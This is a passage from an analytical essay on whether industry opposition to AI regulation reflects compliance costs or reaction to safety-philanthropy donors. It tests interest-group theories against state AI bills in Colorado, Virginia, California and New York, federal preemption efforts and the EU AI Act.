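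Gustavsson raises the other problem, which is that who seems to gain or lose from a policy depends on the starting point. Compared with no tax at all, a progressive income tax takes from a few and gives to many. But if people in one income bracket already pay a marginal rate of 65%, Swedish politicians see a cut to 60% as a gift to a few at everyone else's expense. The same is true of preemption. Compared with existing state laws, it benefits a few developers and its costs fall on a dispersed public, so it resembles client politics. Someone who takes an unregulated industry as the starting point would see it as removing a burden. A company campaigning for preemption might therefore be seeking a favour as much as resisting a rule, and its spending would then be a poor measure of opposition to any particular safety bill.

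### How one organisation provokes another

The political scientist David Truman was more optimistic than Olson about people's readiness to organise. Walker (1983) summarises his theory in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*. When economic or political change disturbs people's lives, they become aware of a shared interest and, if they care enough, form an association. The new association may then disturb other people, who form their own. Groups appear in waves until the system settles down.

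Truman's theory explains how the target view could be true without anyone acting in bad faith. A funded network of think tanks, fellowships and campaign groups is a disturbance, and it could alarm people who had never thought about AI policy. But the theory would treat a new union or a parents' association the same way. The target view therefore also requires that foundation money be more alarming than other kinds of support, perhaps because it looks less accountable or arrived faster.

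Olson thought Truman had assumed what he needed to prove. If hardship and disruption were enough to produce organisations, he argued, British unions should have begun during the Industrial Revolution and not in the calmer years after 1850, though he conceded that unions had been illegal for part of the earlier period. But Olson's objection applies to large groups. He agreed that small groups can organise when they have a reason to, so the two theories make much the same prediction about frontier developers. Their predictions differ for start-up founders, open-source programmers and e/acc supporters. Truman would expect them to mobilise once they felt threatened, while Olson would expect most of them to do nothing unless someone else paid.

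The growth of e/acc seems to support Truman's theory, though only weakly. Olson accepted that people will do things that require almost nothing of them, such as voting on a sunny day, and posting online requires even less. His theory would be much harder to reconcile with evidence that thousands of people without a large stake had given money or months of work.

Olson's book describes a case in which an organisation's funding became a political problem. From 1914 the US government shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states required counties to form an association of farmers before they could have an agent. These associations, called Farm Bureaus, combined into a national federation in 1919. The federation took up lobbying and promoted farm cooperatives, which put it in competition with existing political and business organisations. Olson writes that people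 began to notice a pressure group was receiving public money, and the criticism led to an agreement that limited what county agents could do for it. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, and Olson attributes the decline mainly to that agreement.

The criticism damaged the Farm Bureau, as the target view predicts. But the criticism came after the Farm Bureau had started to compete with other organisations, so rivals who already had a reason to attack it may have seized on the subsidy because it was convenient. The parallel with safety philanthropy is also loose, because taxpayers have grounds to object to how a lobby uses their money, but not to how it uses Moskovitz's.

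Later work on social movements was more specific about when one movement produces another. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996), in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, proposed that a countermovement is likely to appear when three conditions hold:

- the original movement shows signs of success
- its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population
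- political allies are available to help the opposition

Olson and Wilson start from the second condition, so it could hold without any donors. Funding is most likely to affect the first, since money helps a movement succeed. The third depends heavily on who is in office. Meyer and Staggenborg also argued that opposition is more likely to become a lasting movement if its leaders can present the conflict as part of a larger division over values. That is much easier to do with a dispute about whether a few billionaires should decide the future of technology than with one about testing requirements. The donors' visibility could therefore help explain why people without a financial interest joined the opposition and stayed in it.

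### Firms that ask for rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. A company might seek a subsidy, a limit on prices or, most relevant to AI, a barrier that keeps new competitors out. Stigler knew that some rules hurt the industry they cover, but he considered them exceptions. Coglianese, in *Stigler, The Economic Theory of Economic Regulation*, connects this to Olson's work: voters have little incentive to learn about proposals, while businesses with large stakes have both the incentive and the money to influence them.

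On Stigler's theory, a large AI company might well support an expensive licence. But a rule that exempts small developers and puts most of its costs on the largest does little to protect the largest from new competitors. The theory predicts that those companies will oppose such a rule, or at least not pay to get it passed. A company that supports one anyway, as Anthropic has done with some, may expect its competitors to find compliance harder. It may also value its reputation or believe in the rule.

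Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, explained how such a company could end up on the same side as people with no financial interest. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited when the law closed legal liquor shops on Sundays, and Baptists wanted the shops closed for religious reasons. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the law passed, so they needed the Baptists' moral case. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives much older examples of businesses seeking protection through rules, including London weavers who got a clause about cloth into Magna Carta. Looking back in 1999, Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when two quite different groups both want it (quoted in Rick Reviews Books, *Author Interview*, 2014).

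The investor Marc Andreessen has applied Yandle's phrase to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. The comparison makes the capture accusation sound plausible because accusers can concede that the advocates are sincere. In Yandle's story, the Baptists contribute conviction and the bootleggers contribute the financial interest. This fits AI imperfectly, because safety advocates have their own money from donors who would not obviously profit from the rules, and so don't need a company to pay for their campaign. An accuser still has to show that some company shaped the rule or would gain from it.

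Wilson thought that the usual theory of capture was too simple. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s, partly to test it. DeLong says Wilson concluded that looking for one cause of all regulation makes no more sense than looking for one cause of all illness. DeLong adds that capture theory had by then strongly influenced regulatory politics. Many people who had learned to expect capture looked for it and found it. Opponents of AI rules could therefore expect people to listen to an accusation of capture even before any safety donor had made a grant, though without the donors the accusation might have named only companies.

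### An illustrative calculation

The textbook *No Free Lunch* argues that people who face the concentrated costs of a policy will rationally spend up to the amount of those costs to resist it. A company would spend close to that much only if a bill were certain to pass without a campaign and certain to fail with one. How much it spends also depends on the bill's chances and on how much a campaign could change them. Olson wrote that people react to a cost only once it reaches a certain threshold, and he compared this to a hand in a vise, which hurts only once the vise is tight enough.

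An example with invented numbers shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose that a rule would cost the affected firms $200 million, and that a $10 million campaign would halve its chance of passing. If the chance is 10%, the campaign reduces it to 5% and saves the firms 5% of $200 million on average, which is exactly what they spent. Below 10%, the campaign costs more than it saves. In general:

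*lowest chance at which a campaign pays = cost of campaign ÷ (cost of rule × share of the chance that the campaign removes)*

If a story about the donors makes the same campaign more persuasive, so that it cuts the bill's chance of passing by three quarters instead of half, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ (200 × 0.75), or about 6.7%.

| Chance of passing with no campaign | Average saving from an ordinary $10M campaign | Average saving if the campaign can use the donor story |
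|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2M | $3M |
| 8% | $8M | $12M |
| 20% | $20M | $30M |

If advocates raise a bill's chance of passing from 2% to 20%, the firms start to fight it because they now take it seriously, though their interests haven't changed. Unions or alarmed parents who raised the chance by the same amount would have the same effect. Someone who saw only the grants and the campaign that followed might wrongly conclude that the donors had created the opposition.

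The story determines whether the firms campaign only if the bill's chance of passing unopposed is between about 6.7% and 10%. At 2% they don't campaign even with the story, and at 20% they campaign even without it. But at 20% the story still affects the result, because an ordinary campaign cuts the bill's chance to 10% and a campaign with the story cuts it to 5%. The interest view could therefore be right that the firms would have fought the bill anyway, and the donors' visibility could still have halved its remaining chance of passing.

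The calculation assumes that the firms act together. If five firms would each lose $40 million, one firm acting alone would gain from funding a $10 million campaign only once the bill's chance of passing reached 50%. If a hundred firms would each lose $2 million, none would ever fund the campaign alone. This illustrates Olson's argument and shows why a trade association or one large investor can matter more than the total cost of a bill.

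Latent interest, a credible threat and a usable story are therefore separate causes, and donors can affect more than one of them. Paying for able advocates increases the threat, and the donors' wealth and visibility may supply the story. Donors might also affect the latent interest. If companies distrusted the people behind a rule and expected harsh enforcement to double its cost to $400 million, an ordinary campaign would be worth its cost at a 5% chance. This example puts numbers on the best case for Shah's argument, in which the movement's conduct made companies see its rules as more dangerous.

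### What each view should lead one to observe

The interest view and the target view make different predictions about four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | If the interest view is right | If the target view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Companies fight rules with similar costs and chances about equally hard, whoever proposes them. Opposition falls when the demands become cheaper. | Companies and investors fight rules with donor backing harder than similar rules from unions, parents or legislators acting alone. |
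| Dates | Lobbying starts when a costly bill has a real chance of passing. Complaints about donors come later, if at all. | Attacks on the donors come early. Opposition grows after publicity about the funding, even if no bill has become more likely to pass. |
| Targets | Opponents attack whoever stands in their way and change the story when the backers change. | Opponents keep returning to the donors and their grantees, even when other supporters matter more to the bill. |
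| Spending | Most money comes from firms and investors with the most to lose, and it follows the bill's cost and chances. | Some money comes from people with little at stake, or spending rises further than the bill's cost and chances can explain. |

The target view's predictions in the table apply only to visible donor funding. If grants make a bill more likely to pass, both views predict more lobbying, so a simple correlation between grants and lobbying can't show which view is right. If companies respond quietly to another group's bill, that doesn't show they accepted it, since they may have thought it had a 2% chance of passing.

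If opponents choose their messages as opportunistically as Levine thought, even frequent attacks on the donors are weak evidence for the target view. Stronger evidence would be that investors or founders with little to lose joined the fight after learning about the donors, but stayed out of fights over similar rules when the donors weren't involved.

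## Comparison: AI rules that safety philanthropy did not sponsor

Most AI bills deal with issues other than catastrophe, such as job applications, loans, children's chatbots and faked voices. Their backers are usually legislators, consumer groups, unions or parents. If companies fight these bills too, organised opposition to AI regulation can't depend on safety donors. The bills are the closest thing to a control group, but they are better evidence of whether companies fight regulation without those donors than of how hard they would have fought a frontier rule with other backers.

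### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. SB 24-205 aimed to stop discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), developers had to tell their customers how they had trained a system, document the risk of discrimination and report significant risks to the attorney general. Companies that used the systems had to review them every year, tell people when AI was making a decision about them, and hear appeals.

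Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader of the Colorado senate, worked on the bill with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator, so that both states would have identical texts. According to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*, the bill came out of a working group of about 30 state lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, had organised. The forum gets more than 90% of its money from the private sector (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), and its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, later wrote that it had neither sought nor received grants for its work on state legislation.

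That is the Forum's own account, but the lobbying record contains no sign of safety philanthropy either. About 90 organisations had lobbyists working on the bill that spring, going by the list in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and none of them was an AI safety group. Some changed position as the bill changed, but the list includes:

| Registered position | Examples |
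|---|---|
| Supporting | Consumer Reports |
| Seeking amendments | Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Uber, TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the ACLU of Colorado |
| Monitoring | AT&T, DoorDash, T-Mobile, AARP |
| Opposing | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Technology Association, Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce |

Only about ten businesses and business groups ever registered as opposed. Several unions also opposed the bill at first. Both companies and civil liberties groups registered as "seeking amendments", which could mean anything from fixing a definition to removing most of the bill's requirements. Still, nearly everyone with money at stake had hired a lobbyist within a month, which is fast for a bill whose backers had no famous donors and no large campaign. Hospitals, banks, insurers and airlines were on the list because the law put duties on companies that use AI as well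 as those that develop it.

The objections were about cost and competition. In a letter asking Governor Jared Polis for a veto, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that legislators had rushed the bill, that existing laws already covered much of the ground, and that small businesses would give up useful tools for fear of lawsuits and conflicting state rules. The Chamber did not mention in the letter who was behind the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, argued that companies would have to disclose business secrets to their competitors. Polis shared many of these worries but signed the bill "with reservations" and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026.

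Companies then spent two years trying to change the law. In May 2025 Rodriguez proposed a bill to soften it. The hearing record in Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) shows that four witnesses for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber opposed the bill, presumably because they hoped for a weaker law than it offered. TechNet and the state's bankers asked for amendments. Nobody testified in favour, and Rodriguez moved to shelve the bill.

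Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. In *Colorado’s AI Act*, Simon quotes an Axios count of more than 100 companies and organisations that hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's new bill. He treats all 150 as industry lobbyists, although Axios had counted everyone who wanted to shape the bill, whatever their purpose.

The way the negotiations failed is more informative than the number of lobbyists. Rodriguez's draft would have made developers and the companies using their systems jointly liable for violations, so a developer might have had to pay for harm that arose from a customer's use of its system. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that a tentative deal fell apart over that liability. Rodriguez told the senate that business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together but that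 "big tech" rejected the liability. He had reasons to blame big tech, but if he was right, the coalition split between companies that would have gained from sharing the liability and companies that would have taken it on, as the interest view predicts. The legislature agreed only to delay the law until June 30, 2026.

Simon thought the delay showed how resilient the law was, but it didn't last. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, which had no safety donors behind it. Musk had earlier given public support to SB 1047, a bill that safety donors backed. He is hardly a typical executive, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if safety philanthropy's involvement were the cause of industry opposition.

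Polis had meanwhile convened technology companies and consumer advocates to work out a replacement, and he signed it on May 14, 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that had wanted a strong law, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement dropped the duty to take care to avoid discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people about automated decisions and, in some cases, let them correct their data and ask a human to reconsider. Even Rodriguez called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" at the signing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

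The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and business groups are now contesting the rules that will implement it. Jordan Crenshaw, who registered to lobby against the original bill for the U.S. Chamber in 2024, wrote to Colorado for the Chamber in October 2026. His *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and for an estimate of what they will cost. He also thanked officials for several changes. Opposition continued, but it shrank when the demands became cheaper to meet, as the interest view predicts.

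### Virginia's bill and a different villain

In Virginia, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, who sat on the working group's steering committee with Rodriguez, sponsored a similar bill, HB 2094. It drew on Colorado's law and on a model bill from the working group, according to National Law Review. It would have required developers to give information about high-risk systems to the companies using them, and those companies to assess the risk of discrimination. Trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the bill, and he did in March 2025, arguing that it would burden start-ups without large legal departments.

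Consumer groups also objected to the Virginia bill and others like it. These bills waived many duties if a human reviewed the decision, and the groups feared that one person would approve whatever the AI produced, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Some of the opposition therefore came from people who wanted a tougher law.

Opponents of these bills had no safety philanthropist such as Moskovitz or Tallinn to attack, so they chose other targets. In *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (November 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball described the coming state bills as a bureaucracy for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). By early 2025 critics had settled on the Future of Privacy Forum. In a 2025 opinion piece for Fox News, Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder whose money later helped pay for attacks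 on Alex Bores, accused the Forum, the Biden administration and large technology companies of quietly spreading near-identical bills through the states. He pointed to nearly $5 million in federal funding for the Forum and quoted Stigler on how industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

This is nearly the whole capture accusation, with a nonprofit at the centre, outside money and big companies that stand to gain, but it involves no safety donor. Senator Ted Cruz took up the charge in April 2025, in a letter asking Polonetsky how the Forum had used its federal grants. *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, a press release from his Senate Commerce Committee, called the Forum a "woke AI nonprofit". Cruz noted that the Forum had retitled an old announcement about the grants to remove a reference to Biden's executive order on AI.

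The evidence that the grants had paid for state legislation was thin. Polonetsky wrote that they supported work on privacy technology and international data flows. Cruz called the Forum a key player in creating a Texas bill. Polonetsky denied any part in it and pointed out that Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote the bill, had worked with a conservative think tank once led by a member of Trump's cabinet. There was some connection, since Capriglione sat on the working group's steering committee.

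Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, had endorsed the lawmakers' effort while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by one of its hiring tools. Critics who suspect regulatory capture would usually start with a company in that position. Yet free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center concentrated on the Forum, and R Street's Adam Thierer confronted Polonetsky about it on social media.

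The accusations about grants drove away the working group's convenor. Polonetsky announced on February 25, 2025 that the Forum would stop supporting the group because he didn't want "misperceptions" about it to spread to the Forum. It is much less clear whether the accusations changed any votes. Texas legislators cut their bill back severely, but Debevoise & Plimpton's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What’s Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025) attributes that to criticism from industry and state agencies about overreach and enforcement.

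The episode is a partial answer to Shah's first challenge, since opponents did attack people who work on algorithmic discrimination, and the attacks grew as the bills came closer to passing. But Trump returned to office in the same months and made anything connected with diversity a political liability, so opponents might have attacked the Forum anyway.

Lonsdale also complained about "safety-ist" nonprofits that had spent years preparing to staff new agencies. That suspicion probably came partly from earlier fights over catastrophic risk, including the one over SB 1047. Opponents may have been reusing a story they had developed against safety donors. If so, the Forum's experience doesn't show that they would have invented it if those donors had never existed.

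### California's chatbot bill

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for reviewing films and apps for parents, sponsored AB 1064 in 2025 and was a much harder sponsor to attack. The bill, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot (one that imitates a personal relationship) that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or having sexual conversations with the child. Much of the pressure to act came from parents whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots. Safety donors had no visible role in sponsoring the bill, although nobody has traced the funding of every group that supported it.

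TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed AB 1064. The Associated Press reported an estimate from the advocacy group Tech Oversight California that technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the year's chatbot measures. The group opposes the industry and its figure is not limited to AB 1064, but it still shows that companies will spend money fighting AI rules even when no billionaire is funding the other side.

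Opponents mainly argued that the bill was too broad. No company can be sure what a general chatbot will say in every conversation, so they warned that cautious companies would block minors, including students who use chatbots for homework. Newsom accepted this argument when he vetoed the bill in October 2025, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products. The same day, he signed SB 243, a milder law that requires chatbot companies to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a procedure for suicidal users.

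Opponents of AB 1064 argued that children would lose educational tools, but they had no one to attack, since few lobbyists would want to campaign against grieving parents. Defeating the bill did not require an accusation about donors. In January 2026, OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, merged their rival ballot proposals on children and AI. Shah could cite that negotiation as some support, but Common Sense Media also had the credible threat of a popular ballot measure, which would make most companies more willing to negotiate.

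### The push to override state laws

In 2025 the industry and its allies began seeking preemption of state AI laws as a whole. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) notes that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the ban. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

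Very few of the state AI laws that the moratorium would have blocked concerned catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorts that year's state bills on private companies by whether they address particular uses, particular technologies, or liability and accountability. The second group includes rules on frontier models and chatbots. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* cites laws on protecting children and on using AI in hiring as examples of the narrower laws at stake. Tennessee's law against imitating singers' voices helped turn Senator Marsha Blackburn against the moratorium.

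When the Senate voted on the ban, no state had a binding rule on frontier AI. SB 1047 had failed, California did not enact its successor until September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act did not become law until December. The ban would have suspended many laws on other subjects but none of the kind that safety donors had worked for, although it would have blocked those still in progress.

Supporters tried again that autumn, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. Particle News' *Bid to bar state AI laws dropped from defense bill* mentions a six-figure advertising campaign by a pro-Trump group for a single national standard. When Congress again failed to agree, Trump issued an executive order. It directs the attorney general and federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to consider withholding discretionary funds from states that have them, but it can't invalidate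 a state law by itself, as Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) explains.

Colorado's AI law was the administration's favourite example. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law, its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In July a federal proposal again singled out the law, although Colorado had repealed it two months earlier (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

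So the people pushing for preemption had a legal target and an ideological argument that did not come from EA. Each bill on hiring or chatbots also strengthens the usual business argument that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, since a few frontier laws alone would make a small patchwork. Oduro, who works for the research group Data & Society and favours regulation, argues that industry has warned about "stifling innovation" in response to almost every serious AI proposal. Her examples begin with a 2021 California bill on automated decisions and a 2022 federal bill on algorithmic accountability, both of which came before anyone had sponsored a frontier bill.

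But the laws that opponents cite may not be the ones that motivate them. A law on hiring tools costs a company like OpenAI much less than it costs Workday. An investor in frontier developers might care mostly about the laws in California and New York but talk about Colorado's, because discrimination laws annoy Republican senators more reliably than safety-testing laws do. No one seems to have measured how much of the industry's lobbying for preemption concerned each kind of law, and public speeches are a poor guide to it. The campaign shows that opponents could make a case without mentioning frontier safety, but not that they would have pushed for preemption three times in one year without frontier bills.

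### Whether opponents fought as hard

The number of lobbyists in Denver does not show that companies fought the Colorado law at least as hard as any frontier bill, because the law covered hospitals, banks, insurers and almost any employer that used AI to screen applicants. A hundred organisations with a modest interest each can hire more lobbyists than five developers with a great deal at stake. A fair comparison would require measuring spending per affected company relative to the expected cost of the rule. There is no reliable estimate of that cost, and the U.S. Chamber was still asking Colorado for one in October 2026.

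The laws were also at different stages. SB 24-205 won final passage 28 days after it was introduced, so companies had little time to build a public campaign, and many may have preferred to amend a bill that was likely to pass. Afterwards, they had more reason to fight it, because it was a law with a start date rather than a bill that might fail.

No venture capital firms appear on the 2024 lobbying list, and neither do OpenAI or Anthropic. But by August 2025, venture capitalists were among those arguing against the Colorado law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025). The interest view can explain this, since the law was closer to taking effect. However, the fight over SB 1047 came in between, and many founders and investors had learned from it to pay attention to state legislatures. People who have fought one AI bill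 will probably be more suspicious of the next, whoever wrote it.

Virginia's bill, AB 1064, the special session and the preemption push are less useful as controls because they all came after safety philanthropy had already affected the politics of AI. The cleanest American evidence is from Colorado in April and May 2024, when the opposition was broad and prompt but mostly polite. Companies would probably have lobbied on costly AI rules without any safety donors, but they might not have been as angry.

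The hostility was also less personal than it later became in the politics of frontier AI. Cruz's inquiry must have been unpleasant for Polonetsky, but critics of the Forum attacked an organisation and its grants. Nobody seems to have punished Rodriguez or Maldonado for their bills with a campaign like the one against Bores. But AI companies barely spent on elections when the two introduced those bills, so the timing alone may explain why they faced no such campaign.

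### The EU AI Act as a mixed case

Europe offers earlier evidence that is closer to the subject of frontier rules because it concerns general-purpose models. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on how AI is used. Its strictest duties applied to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and it contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament added rules for those models over the next two years.

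Companies resisted the additions early on, mostly in private. According to documents that TIME obtained and published in June 2023, OpenAI sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few people outside the field had heard of the donors. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties belonged with whoever applied a model to a risky purpose, not with the developer. The deal in Colorado broke up three years later over the same dispute about who should be liable.

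The resistance became public in June 2023, after the Parliament had adopted its version. More than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault, Siemens and Heineken, warned in an open letter that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. They objected in particular to heavy regulation of foundation models (large models that other products build on) regardless of how people used them. Brewers and car makers don't train such models, but they may have feared that suppliers would raise prices or withhold products, though signing a letter takes so little effort that even Olson would have expected some companies to do it.

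In autumn 2023, the resistance to the EU's AI Act came from governments. France and Germany each had a company developing its own models, the young firm Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct, and for several weeks it looked as though the whole Act might fail. The final deal in December kept binding duties, including stricter ones for the models trained with the most computing power.

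These opponents argued that Brussels was about to cripple Europe's few AI companies and leave the market to the Americans. The argument did not depend on foundation grants, and it appealed to ministers who had no financial interest in Mistral. National pride can apparently motivate some of the opposition that the view examined here attributes to resentment of donors.

The case supports the interest view less strongly than it would if safety philanthropy had stayed out of it, because the Future of Life Institute was involved from the beginning. The institute responded to the Commission's 2021 proposal by asking for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, employed staff to work on the law, and ran a widely used website and newsletter about it. In March 2023, while the Parliament was still writing its version, the institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training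 the most powerful models, which made catastrophic risk front-page news. Buterin's gift had made the institute rich by then. European companies were therefore opposing rules that a donor-funded group had helped to put on the agenda.

It is hard to say how much the Future of Life Institute's work on the Act helped. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave politicians a strong reason of their own to think about general-purpose models. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organisations signed a brief from the AI Now Institute that similarly demanded that the Act not exempt general-purpose AI. Many of the signatories came from AI ethics and were critical of the talk about catastrophe. Companies would probably have faced some such rule even if the Future of Life Institute had not worked on the Act, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

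The law's later history is a better test, because the same Act contains both donor-backed duties and older ones. By March 2026, lawyers at Loeb & Loeb thought the Act looked delayed and less certain because of worries about stifling innovation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties had been in the Commission's first draft, and they resemble Colorado's. The duties on general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute had worked for, had already begun to apply in August 2025. If opponents had cared most about the donors' involvement, they would probably have focused on the general-purpose duties. But the high-risk duties affect far more companies, and the technical standards for complying with them were late, so officials also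 had practical reasons to postpone them.

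## Comparison: frontier AI bills with the same backers and different demands

Groups with ties to safety donors backed three state bills on frontier models in 2024 and 2025: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and the RAISE Act in New York. Many of the same people worked on them, but the bills differed greatly in what they required of developers. If companies were reacting mainly to the donors, they should have fought all three about equally hard, whereas if they were reacting to the cost of compliance, they should have fought SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act much harder than SB 53.

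### Three bills from one network

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy funded the center (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The second sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth movement that worked on many AI issues. The third, Economic Security California Action, came from outside the AI safety movement. Its parent organisation is best known for promoting guaranteed income.

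In June 2024, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). No model then available to the public was that large. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable and required outside audits from 2028.

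California's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, that is at most $10 million and then $30 million. If a model caused harm or was about to, the attorney general could also have sought damages or an order to shut it down.

The committee's staff thought these requirements were "not onerous", because they resembled what developers already claimed to do. The state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In August legislators weakened it by dropping the proposed regulator, removing a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and limiting civil penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Both houses passed the amended bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out the largest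 models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Both ideas had been in SB 1047. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about whistleblowers in their long letters against that earlier bill. In July 2025, just after Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws, Wiener expanded SB 53 into what MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) called a robust AI safety bill. The additions followed a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

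SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It doesn't require audits or a means of shutting models down, or create liability for the harm a model causes. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too, but the Secure AI Project replaced Hendrycks's group. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then run the Future Fund, the charity that gave away Bankman-Fried's money. Anyone who wanted to link the sponsors to EA donors therefore had at least as much evidence to cite in 2025 as in 2024.

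In New York, Alex Bores and a state senator, Andrew Gounardes, wrote the RAISE Act, and Encode campaigned for it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before SB 53. That version barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

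| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backers** | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Bores and Gounardes, with support from Encode |
| **Ties to safety donors** | Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety | A founder had worked for Open Philanthropy and FTX's charity | Some of the same advocates |
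| **Who is covered** | Developers of models that cost over $100M to train | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500M | As passed, developers that spent over $100M on training; as rewritten, revenue over $500M |
| **Duties** | Safety protocol, shutdown, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish safety plans and reports, report incidents | As passed, safety protocol and no release at unreasonable risk; as rewritten, close to SB 53 |
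| **Penalties and liability** | 10% of a model's cost, then 30%; damages for harm | Up to $1M per violation | As passed, $10M, then $30M; as rewritten, $1M, then $3M |
| **Main opponents** | Meta, Google, OpenAI, investors, trade associations, members of Congress | Trade associations | Trade associations and investors |
| **Main supporters** | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk | Anthropic | Hinton and Bengio; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |
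| **Amendments** | No regulator, no perjury, fewer penalties | No audits | Most duties and penalties cut |
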